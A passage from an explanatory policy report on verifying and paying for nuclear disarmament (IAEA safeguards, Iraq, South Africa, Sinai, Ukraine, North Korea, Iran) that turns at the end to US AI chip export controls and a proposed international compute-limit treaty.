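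The diplomatic response has been slow too. The IAEA's board did not report its June 2025 finding against Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China now want credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections fully resume. A state that has already been bombed may thus demand a guarantee before it accepts verification.

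### From declaration to inspection

Under comprehensive safeguards, a state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors then visit each plant to check that it matches the design, because an undisclosed pipe could carry material past the measuring points.

The next step is accounting, which the IAEA treats as its basic measure. The operator records everything that enters and leaves, and takes stock at regular intervals. The inspectors then calculate

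material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an ordinary power reactor, the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so there should be no difference between the recorded and measured amounts. Plants that handle powders and liquids always have some discrepancy, because small amounts stick to pipes and every measurement has some error. Cochran's example is a small reprocessing plant that treats 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium. An accounting error of 0.5 to 1 per cent would leave 4 to 8 kilograms in doubt, up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times as large could lose that much in about a month without anyone being sure that it had.

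If inspectors reacted to every small discrepancy, they would repeatedly accuse honest operators. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. More sensitive tests for cheating would produce more false alarms unless the measurements improved.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. A camera can record an unexpected movement of fuel. A cheating state might tamper with either, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

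During an inspection, the team compares the records with the items on site and measures a random sample. If a store holds 100 containers and 10 are dummies that conceal a theft, inspectors who measure 20 containers have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If there is only one dummy, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A state is therefore less likely to be caught in any one inspection if it steals a little at a time, but it then needs longer to collect enough for a bomb, and each further theft gives inspectors another chance to catch it.

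Many members of weapon-free zones have hardly any nuclear material, so they can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these procedures. The IAEA has been revising the protocol's terms for twenty years because the old version gave it too little information. The IAEA draws no conclusion about states that keep the old version, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted with concern.

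### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq had comprehensive safeguards throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and accounted for the material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they needed to in Iraq. That June, a team photographed trucks hurrying away with large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they would not give the documents back.

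Iraq had also planned to misuse material that the IAEA was checking. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The IAEA inspected that fuel only about every six months, so Iraq could have had months to work before inspectors noticed that the fuel was missing. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted the programme, which Iraq admitted only in 1995.

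The two failures needed different remedies. More frequent inspections would have helped protect the declared fuel, but would not have revealed an enrichment plant that Iraq had never declared. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to look for other measures. Existing agreements already allowed some, such as swabbing surfaces in plants it was entitled to enter and analysing the dust for traces of enriched uranium. Others required new legal powers, which were set out in the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

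A state with an Additional Protocol must also tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, certain exports, and activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check these declarations and look for undeclared work. In 2019 and 2020, they took samples at places Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Until it resumes, the IAEA says, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

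Inspectors have less freedom under the protocol than they had in Iraq, since they need a reason to ask for access to most places and the state can protect sensitive information. Reaching a conclusion also takes time. By June 2026 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others that had both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol in force.

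Central Asia is the only zone whose treaty makes the Additional Protocol compulsory, largely because the other four treaties opened for signature before the model protocol existed. The region also had more to account for, since Kazakhstan had inherited a test site, a reactor that produced plutonium and a store of highly enriched uranium. The United States flew out most of the uranium in 1994, and strict inspections helped reassure outsiders that nothing was left. The treaty also bars members from selling nuclear material to any non-nuclear state that has no Additional Protocol. This condition is significant because Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer.

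### Regional inspectors

The zones mostly add a way for neighbours to question one another to the IAEA's routine inspections. According to *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), no member of any zone has ever used the procedures that would bring the agency into a fact-finding mission or inspection after a complaint.

In Latin America, members report regularly to OPANAL, the region's permanent agency, that nothing the treaty bans has taken place on their territory. The treaty originally let OPANAL send inspectors to investigate suspected violations. A 1992 amendment gave that power to the IAEA alone, partly because the countries with the largest nuclear industries worried about commercial secrets. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that governments still often take concerns to OPANAL first, and that regular consultation keeps suspicions from becoming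 entrenched.

Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 by creating a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, which gives both first-hand knowledge of an old rival. Two neighbours could in theory agree to overlook each other's cheating, so the IAEA inspects as well. It does so under an agreement among the two countries and the two agencies that took effect in March 1994 and also meets both countries' obligations under the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

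Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted an Additional Protocol. Brazil has been particularly protective of its enrichment technology, and in 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it check the flow of uranium without seeing the machines in full. ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, shows that rivals can open their plants to each other. But they had already begun visiting each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, so the agency was at least as much a result of their reconciliation as a cause of it.

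Under the Treaty of Bangkok, a Southeast Asian state can ask for a fact-finding mission, with IAEA participation, when it doubts that a neighbour is complying. No state asked for one even after the reports about Myanmar around 2010. Members may have settled their doubts quietly or been unwilling to accuse a fellow member of ASEAN. An unused procedure can still deter cheating, but it is unlikely to deter a government that never expects its neighbours to invoke it.

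Africa's commission can request an IAEA inspection if it finds enough substance in a member's complaint. But it has few staff, and Samuel and colleagues say it lacks the means to check members' reports on site. In the South Pacific, a member can ask another for the overall conclusions of the IAEA's latest report on that country, which takes almost no resources and does not require anyone to make an accusation.

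### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa took apart its six bombs and melted down the uranium before it joined the NPT in July 1991, without telling any outsiders. Inspectors arrived that November to check its declared material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the arsenal until March 1993. The IAEA then had to verify the destruction of weapons that no outsider had ever seen.

The inspectors, now joined by nuclear weapons specialists, used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had produced, and compared this with what South Africa still had. The figures did not agree at first, so the inspectors had to check how much uranium-235 was in the plant's waste. They also interviewed former staff, studied the surviving records of the bombs and visited the buildings where the work had been done. In the Kalahari desert, they watched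 workers make two deep test shafts unusable.

The IAEA reported in 1993 that it had found no sign that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete or that any part of its weapons programme continued. South Africa had destroyed most of its design documents, which kept the designs from spreading but also removed evidence. To compensate, it let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

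Larger arsenals would be harder to check. If inspectors can reconstruct past production to within 5 per cent, a stock of 500 kilograms of uranium-235 leaves 25 kilograms, or one significant quantity, in doubt. For 800 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what outside experts think Israel has produced, the same error would be 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. Good records and physical evidence from the reactor could reduce the error, but Israel's neighbours would probably have to accept some remaining doubt. The African treaty provides for the IAEA to verify the dismantling itself, but South Africa had dismantled its weapons before the treaty was concluded.

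### Antarctica and Sinai

Some bans concern where states put soldiers and equipment, which are easier to see than a few kilograms of metal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and all nuclear explosions. Every state with a say in running the continent may appoint observers, who can inspect all stations and equipment at any time, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. They can also inspect from the air. Only an observer's own country has jurisdiction over them, so the state being inspected cannot arrest them.

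New Zealand made the first inspection in Antarctica in 1963, and the United States inspected Soviet stations there the following year. Observers have since made dozens of visits without finding a serious military breach, and they now spend much of their time on environmental rules. The Soviet Union refused such inspections at home but accepted them in Antarctica because its stations there held few secrets. The system works well, but its success is weak evidence of what a state would allow near its missile bases.

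Sinai is a harder test, because Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in 25 years. In September 1975 they agreed that Israel would withdraw from the Mitla and Giddi passes, which control the main routes through the peninsula's mountains. Each side kept an electronic listening station nearby. American civilians watched over both stations and placed sensors along the approaches to detect vibration, sound or heat. When a sensor detected movement, an operator could check with a camera or from a watch station. The Americans reported any violation to both governments, so neither had to rely on the other's account of what had crossed the passes.

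The peace treaty of 1979 went further by dividing Sinai into zones:

- In the west, nearest the Suez Canal, Egypt may keep a division of up to 22,000 soldiers with 230 tanks.
- In the middle it may have only lightly armed border units.
- In the east, along the Israeli border, it may have only civil police, alongside international forces.
- Israel accepted limits of its own on a narrow strip on its side.

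Egyptian tanks would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open desert to reach Israel. The crossing would give Israel time to respond, and verification ensures that Israel learns of the advance early enough to use that time.

Egypt and Israel expected UN troops to monitor their peace treaty, but the Soviet Union would have vetoed them. The United States helped set up an independent body instead, the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982. It runs checkpoints and patrols, checks compliance with the treaty's military limits at least twice a month, and must make an extra check within 48 hours if either side asks. Its soldiers can report a breach but are not there to fight an army that commits one. The observers can count troops and tanks, but the two governments have to agree on how many are allowed. Over the past fifteen years Israel has agreed to let Egypt bring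 in more troops to fight militants. In 2025 Israeli officials complained that Egypt had exceeded what they had approved, which Egypt denied.

### Ships and aircraft

No zone applies equivalent checks to visiting warships and military aircraft. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (1997), the United States supported zones only if each member remained free to allow such visits and passage through international straits and the high seas remained free. A member may refuse a visit, as New Zealand did, but cannot search the ship, because warships are immune from inspection by foreign states.

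The main obstacle is what inspections would reveal, not technology. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors in the Black Sea on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which carried a nuclear cruise missile for the test. A detector on the launch tube identified the warhead, and a Soviet helicopter detected its neutrons from tens of metres away. But a navy that let port authorities do this would also reveal which of its ships were unarmed, and an enemy could then concentrate on the armed ones. This is an example of the exposure problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

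The United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s, so most of its port visits since then have raised no practical question about whether the vessels carried them. But it is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, due in the 2030s. Australia is also preparing an air base at Tindal for American B-52 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. In 2023 it said it respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of such weapons. The South Pacific treaty allows visits but bans stationing. If bombers rotate through a base for months at a time, outsiders cannot tell whether they are carrying nuclear weapons, and governments can disagree about when a visit has become a deployment.

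Naval reactors create another gap, in the accounting for nuclear material. Under comprehensive safeguards, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to power a submarine, after making arrangements with the IAEA. Inspectors then cannot visit the fuel as they would in a power station, sometimes for decades. Australia's future submarines will run on highly enriched uranium, and Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine. The IAEA is still discussing with such countries how it could confirm that no fuel has gone missing.

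Britain had ratified both protocols to the Treaty of Tlatelolco when it sent its fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. Some of the ships carried nuclear depth charges. The British government confirmed this only in 2003, and said that the weapons had never entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or of any South American country. The Latin American zone had the most developed institutions of any zone, but they provided no way to check this claim.

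## What have states been paid for giving up a weapon?

Even after inspectors have confirmed that a weapon is gone, the state that gave it up may want something in exchange. Payment raises B, which stands for the benefit of joining in the participation test. That can be enough to persuade a state to join when its survival is not at stake or the weapon is of doubtful use. States have mostly paid in four ways.

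| Payment | Main example | What the recipient keeps if the payer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian technology | Reactors for North Korea | Only what the supplier has finished |
| Money or fuel | Reactor fuel for Ukraine | Everything already delivered |
| Sanctions relief | Libya and Iran | Past earnings, but no further trade |
| Conventional arms or aid | Military aid to Egypt | The equipment, while spare parts last |

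### The general bargain in the NPT

Non-nuclear members of the NPT renounce the bomb and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible.

Article IV of the NPT does not specify how much nuclear technology suppliers must share or when, so they decide what to sell and to whom. The main exporters have long been reluctant to sell plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, because the same plants can make material for bombs. Iran regards enrichment as part of its right under Article IV, but the United States disputes this. In 2008 the exporters agreed to trade with India, which had never joined the NPT, so India gained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its nuclear weapons.

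The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than the NPT's. In a 2009 agreement with the United States it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and it then bought four reactors from South Korea. The agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour more generous ones, and the US deal with Saudi Arabia may soon give it reason to ask. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, warns that the Trump administration's deal could overturn fifty years of American non-proliferation policy, despite the president's claims that enrichment is ruled out.

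Article IV offers the same benefits to every member, including those that never considered building a bomb. States with a weapon or an advanced programme have asked for more.

### Ukraine: fuel for warheads

Ukraine's officials concluded soon after independence that they could hardly afford to maintain a nuclear force. *Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2016) reports that they still wanted four issues settled before they gave up the Soviet warheads. Two concerned payment: the value of the uranium in the warheads and the cost of destroying the missiles and silos. The other two were security assurances, which became the Budapest Memorandum, and the conditions of the dismantling.

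A plant can dilute the highly enriched uranium in a warhead and turn it into fuel for power stations. Russia could therefore pay for the warheads with something that Ukraine badly needed, since its reactors supplied up to 46 per cent of its electricity in winter. The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under the text in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), the first ten months would go as follows:

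- Russia would deliver fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.
- Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of the total, and Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them.
- The United States would advance Russia $60 million, to be deducted from what it owed for Russian uranium, because Russia's atomic ministry could not afford to start making the fuel.

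The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling under the Nunn-Lugar programme. By March it had committed $177 million and planned to add $175 million more, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

The three presidents kept two terms out of the published text. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised in a private letter that the last warhead would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend at home. Boris Yeltsin promised compensation for the shorter-range warheads that Ukraine had already sent to Russia in 1992. He kept this private because other former Soviet republics might have asked for the same.

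Ukraine had given up those shorter-range warheads before agreeing on a price. When it asked for compensation in 1993, Russia refused to provide fuel in exchange. Ukraine could press the claim only because it still held its long-range warheads. The American negotiator Strobe Talbott suggested that Russia write off some of Ukraine's gas debt, which stood at $1.5–2 billion and which Russia had little hope of collecting. In February 1994 the two governments agreed that Russia would write off $400–520 million, and they set monthly schedules for warheads and fuel.

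The first 60 warheads left in March. Ukraine complained that the fuel was slow to come, but deliveries had begun by April. The first train carried 120 fuel assemblies for the Chernobyl power station, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl*. In May 1996 a quarrel over the debt write-off nearly stopped the final transfers. The governments resolved it, and the last two trains of warheads left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

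Once those trains had left, Ukraine had no warheads to bargain with. That September the Russian supplier, TVEL, said it would stop making fuel for Ukraine because Ukrainian power stations had paid only a tenth of the $25 million they owed for that year's deliveries, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2005). This was a commercial dispute and did not breach the 1994 deal. Ukraine had also planned to put income from the compensation fuel into a fund for building its own fuel industry, but only a fraction of the money reached the fund, and Ukraine went on buying fuel from Russia.

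Kravchuk later put fair compensation at about $250 billion, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. When the pact was signed, Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* mentioned $1 billion in future profits from the warheads' uranium. The negotiators had priced the warheads as fuel, and nobody tried to price the deterrent that Ukraine might have built from them.

### North Korea: reactors and oil for a freeze

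In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb. It was also building two larger reactors that, by an American estimate, could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year (Niksch 2002, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*). In the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze all three reactors and its reprocessing plant.

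In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. The reactors would be of a type less suited to making bomb material. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as replacing the energy that the frozen reactors would have supplied, though satellite photographs reportedly showed no power lines attached to those reactors.

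The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and oil. South Korea took on 70 per cent of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion and Japan contributed $1 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States sought money for the oil, whose annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million.

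The reactors fell far behind schedule. By the end of 2001 KEDO had spent more than $745 million in loans and had over 1,100 people on the site, but it had started digging the foundations only that September, according to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). North Korea had withdrawn about half its 185 workers in a dispute over their contracts, so the contractor brought in about 430 from Uzbekistan. By late 2002 most estimates put completion well after 2010.

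North Korea's largest concessions were also years away. The US Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the agreement postponed three steps for at least five years: dismantling the old plants, inspecting suspected waste sites and removing used fuel rods. The inspections could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. They said North Korea admitted to the programme, which it later denied. KEDO suspended oil deliveries in November and slowed work on the reactors to a minimum, according to Brookings (2006). North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the Yongbyon reactor and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

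By November 2005 North Korea was demanding reactors before it would accept inspections, and the United States had persuaded its partners to end the light-water reactor project (Southeast Missourian's *U.S., partners agree to end North Korean light-water reactor project*). KEDO formally terminated it on 31 May 2006, blaming North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the required steps. VOA (2006) reported that North Korea refused to let KEDO remove its equipment. South Korea and Japan kept the reactor parts they had not yet delivered. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

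Figures from KEDO's accounts, reproduced in Wikipedia's *KEDO funding*, add up to about $395 million for oil from 1995 to 2002 and $1.56 billion for the reactors by 2004. Nearly 30 per cent of the reactor money came in 2003 and 2004, after the oil deliveries had stopped. North Korea used the oil but never received any electricity from the reactors.

### Egypt and Israel: aid for limits in Sinai

Under their 1979 peace treaty, Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula, with its oilfields and two modern air bases, to Egypt, and Egypt accepted limits on its forces there. Neither country gave up a type of weapon.

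The United States paid both Israel and Egypt. In 1979 Congress approved a special package of $4.8 billion, with $3 billion for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt. Israel's share included $800 million in grants to build replacement air bases in the Negev desert. Most of the remaining money for both countries was loans to buy American weapons. The United States also promised to help Israel obtain oil if it could not buy enough elsewhere.

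Egypt and Israel made their concessions to each other in stages. Israel withdrew from the western two-thirds of Sinai by January 1980, the two countries exchanged ambassadors that February, and Israel withdrew from the rest in April 1982.

American aid then became annual. Egypt has usually received $1.3 billion in military aid a year since 1987, and inflation has cut its real value by nearly two-thirds. Israel receives more, $3.8 billion a year under an agreement covering 2019 to 2028, but it would probably get much of this without the treaty.

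The peace treaty does not require the aid, though some Egyptian politicians treat the aid as part of the deal. In 2012, when members of Congress threatened to cut it, a leader of the Muslim Brotherhood warned that Egypt might reconsider the treaty. The United States withheld tanks, aircraft and missiles in 2013, after the Egyptian army overthrew the elected president, and released them in 2015. Egypt kept to the treaty throughout. It had good reasons of its own to avoid another war with Israel, so the aid may have mattered less than its cost suggests.

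Egypt also risks little by accepting yearly payments, because if they stopped, it could drive its tanks back into Sinai within days. A state that has handed over its warheads has no comparable response.

### The hold-up problem

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party makes a commitment it cannot undo and its partner can then demand better terms. A state that gives up a weapon before it has been fully paid faces this problem, because the weapon is hard to recover and the payer can stop paying at any time. If the payer goes first, the recipient may take the money and keep the weapon.

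As in the earlier example of Israel and the Arab states, splitting the exchange into stages reduces both risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values its 100 warheads at 100. A rival would gain 150 from the disarmament and offers payments worth 120. In a single exchange, the state loses 100 if it hands over everything and the rival does not pay, while the rival loses 120 if it pays in advance and receives nothing. If they instead trade ten warheads for a payment of 12 in each of ten stages, a default by the other side would cost the state at most 10 and the rival at most 12.

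Each remaining stage is worth only 2 to the state and 3 to the rival, so the incentive to continue can disappear well before the last stage. With three stages left, a rival that takes a batch without paying saves 12 and gives up only 9 from the later stages. A state that foresees this may stop early. Simultaneous delivery makes such a default harder, which is why the 1994 timetable paired warheads with fuel. A wider relationship also helps keep the exchange going. Ukraine wanted American aid and closer ties with NATO, and both depended on its finishing the transfers.

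The last few batches of warheads provide most of the deterrence, but the example treats every batch as equally valuable. Suppose the state values each of the first nine batches at 2 and the last at 82. If the rival pays 12 for each, the state collects 108 for weapons it valued at 18, then refuses to give up the last ten warheads. The rival could instead pay in proportion to value, 2.4 for each early batch and 98.4 for the last. But the last exchange would then put 82 at risk for the state and 98.4 for the rival, so most of the original problem would remain.

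Ukraine's deal largely avoided this difficulty. Ukraine could not launch the missiles on its own, so the last hundred warheads were worth little more to it than the first hundred, and Russia could pay in fuel for the uranium in each one. Under the Agreed Framework, both sides faced the difficulty. A reactor that is nine-tenths complete produces no electricity, and North Korea could keep its plutonium and its secrets until the final years.

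### A shared enrichment plant in the Gulf

Some proposals would replace the payment with an enrichment plant owned jointly by several countries. Each would draw fuel from it and could see what the others were doing. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly run an enrichment company, Urenco, since the 1970s. That arrangement did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network later supplied Libya, from taking centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

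Iran has its own experience of joint ownership. Under the Shah, it lent $1 billion to build Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, and gained the right to a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran fell out with France and never received any enriched uranium. France eventually repaid the loan with interest, but Iranian officials still cite the episode as a reason to enrich at home.

In May 2025 Iran proposed an enrichment consortium with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, argues that Iran would keep some enrichment and gain some protection against attack, while its Gulf neighbours would learn more about its programme and gain some control over it.

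The governments could not agree on where to put the plant. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Persian Gulf, so that the United States could say that nobody was enriching on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators planned to suggest Kish or Qeshm, both Iranian islands (The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*). The location matters because Iran could seize a plant on its own territory and use it for a bomb, while its partners could cut Iran off from a plant elsewhere, as France had done.

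Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, before the negotiators had settled this. A consortium was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the Abha Foundation (2026), which thought the second war had made it politically harder to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. In April a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Nikzad, described a smaller version. He said a consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia was supposed to dilute 450 kilograms of enriched uranium inside Iran, but the United States backed out (Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026)).

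Negotiators have since focused on more familiar forms of compensation. Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that Iran offered in September to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. A draft reported at the end of October included financial incentives, with China and Russia as guarantors (i24NEWS, *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country*, 2026).

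On 9 November, Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, cited a Saudi television report of a plan by Pakistan and Qatar. Iran would dilute its stockpile and readmit inspectors, but could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent on its own territory. It would receive $6–9 billion of its frozen funds, and the United States would end its naval blockade. The account does not mention a shared plant, and no final agreement appears to have followed by early December.

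### Does payment reward proliferators?

Critics object that paying a state to give up a weapon encourages others to start building one. In 2002, the Bush administration refused to negotiate a new deal with North Korea, arguing that it would reward violations of earlier ones. Critics had some reason for concern, because in missile talks in 1999 and 2000 North Korea had asked for $1 billion a year just to stop exporting missiles. The United States refused, but it lifted major sanctions in return for a pause in missile tests.

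Defenders of payment compare it with the likely alternatives. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. In that time, the small reactor alone could have made plutonium for about eight bombs, and KEDO's members provided roughly $1.5 billion for oil and reactors, or a little under $200 million for each bomb avoided. The figure would be far lower if North Korea would have finished its larger reactors without the freeze. Charles Kartman, who had run KEDO, argued when the project ended that isolating and threatening hostile governments does nothing for the long-term problem (Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*).

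It also seems unlikely that many governments would start a nuclear programme just to sell it, because they would have to spend heavily and risk sanctions or attack for a payment that might never come. The danger is greater with a state that already has a programme, because it can sell one part and keep another. North Korea accepted payment for freezing its plutonium plants while it looked for a way to enrich uranium.

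Payment can also seem unfair to states that showed restraint earlier. Under the plan reported in November 2026, Iran would keep the right to enrich uranium, which the Emirates gave up in 2009 without having built a centrifuge. Yearly payments that depend on inspections would address some of these problems, since a state caught cheating would lose the remaining payments. But an honest state would have to wait each year for a foreign parliament to approve the money, as KEDO had to wait for Congress to fund the oil.

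## What would states want in return for limits on AI compute?

Most compute is used for civilian work. Hospitals, banks and software companies need the same chips as an army, so a state that banned them would damage its own economy, whereas a state that hands over a warhead, which has no civilian use, loses only military power. In the participation test, B, the benefit of joining, would therefore start out negative, and somebody would have to make up the difference before security was discussed.

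A ban on chips would also keep less military capability out of a region than a ban on warheads. Companies and armies in a country without data centres can rent computing time abroad over the internet. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A foreign power could also train a model at home and use it to break into the networks of a region that hosts no chips. Missiles can reach a nuclear-weapon-free zone from outside too, but its members at least know that their neighbours have no warheads. Members of a chip-free region would not have the same assurance, because their neighbours could still rent computing time abroad.

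Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a region that limits AI compute. It would need promises about how outside powers use AI, and each kind of nuclear guarantee has a rough counterpart. Outside powers could promise not to attack members with AI systems (a negative security assurance), to help members defend their networks (a positive security assurance), or to limit their own AI (matching restraint).

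The promise of non-use would probably be the weakest of these. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but the victim of a cyberattack may not learn for months who was responsible, or whether an AI system helped. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an attack, since armies use AI for translation and logistics too. Members could more easily check whether help with defence had arrived or a rival had shut down a data centre.

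### Exclusion without consent

The closest thing to a compute-free region is the group of countries that the United States has cut off from its best chips. These countries did not agree to the limits and received nothing in return. The controls began in October 2022, mainly to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and Japan, the Netherlands and other states in the supply chain later joined.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported that 18 destinations, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips without a cap. Most others could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million through 2027. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the cap equalled just under 50,000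 H100s. Cloud companies that met American security conditions could exceed it. The lowest tier, which included China and Russia, remained barred from buying the chips.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the tiers. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft replacement that would also have applied to allies. For purchases of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give assurances to the American government. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could have required visits from American officials. For larger exports, officials were considering whether to demand investment in American data centres or "security guarantees".

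Under the draft Reuters reported, the importing state would have given the guarantee, apparently a promise to keep the chips secure and out of the wrong hands. The United States would have promised only to sell the chips, not to protect the buyer. The administration withdrew the draft.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had found a way around the controls by renting time on chips elsewhere, which the rules seemed to allow. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Some chips may also have reached China. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it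 in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule restricting the rental of AI chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 758 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, adding them to roughly 40 countries already on the list, by Legal 500's count. Companies with American parents are exempt from this second requirement if they report their shipments. The rule also formally repealed the tiers. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI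 Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority to regulate rented computing, since a bill to grant that authority has not become law.

Exclusion has also encouraged China to make its own chips. The United States now licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that few orders had come in because China was building its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American security conditions, which had earlier held up deliveries, may also explain some of the shortfall in orders. China can retaliate too. It threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and it supplies rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

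The American record is discouraging for a state considering whether to rely on foreign compute. In less than two years, Washington issued one set of rules, abandoned it, drafted another, withdrew that, and then imposed licence requirements on five more countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally. A country without its own chips would have had to adjust to each change, with little to offer in return except money.

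### A ban led by the United States and China

Exclusion by agreement would look different if the largest owners of compute accepted limits themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a plan in fifteen draft articles. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The draft was written in November 2025, and a version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

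| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but below these limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or networked | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

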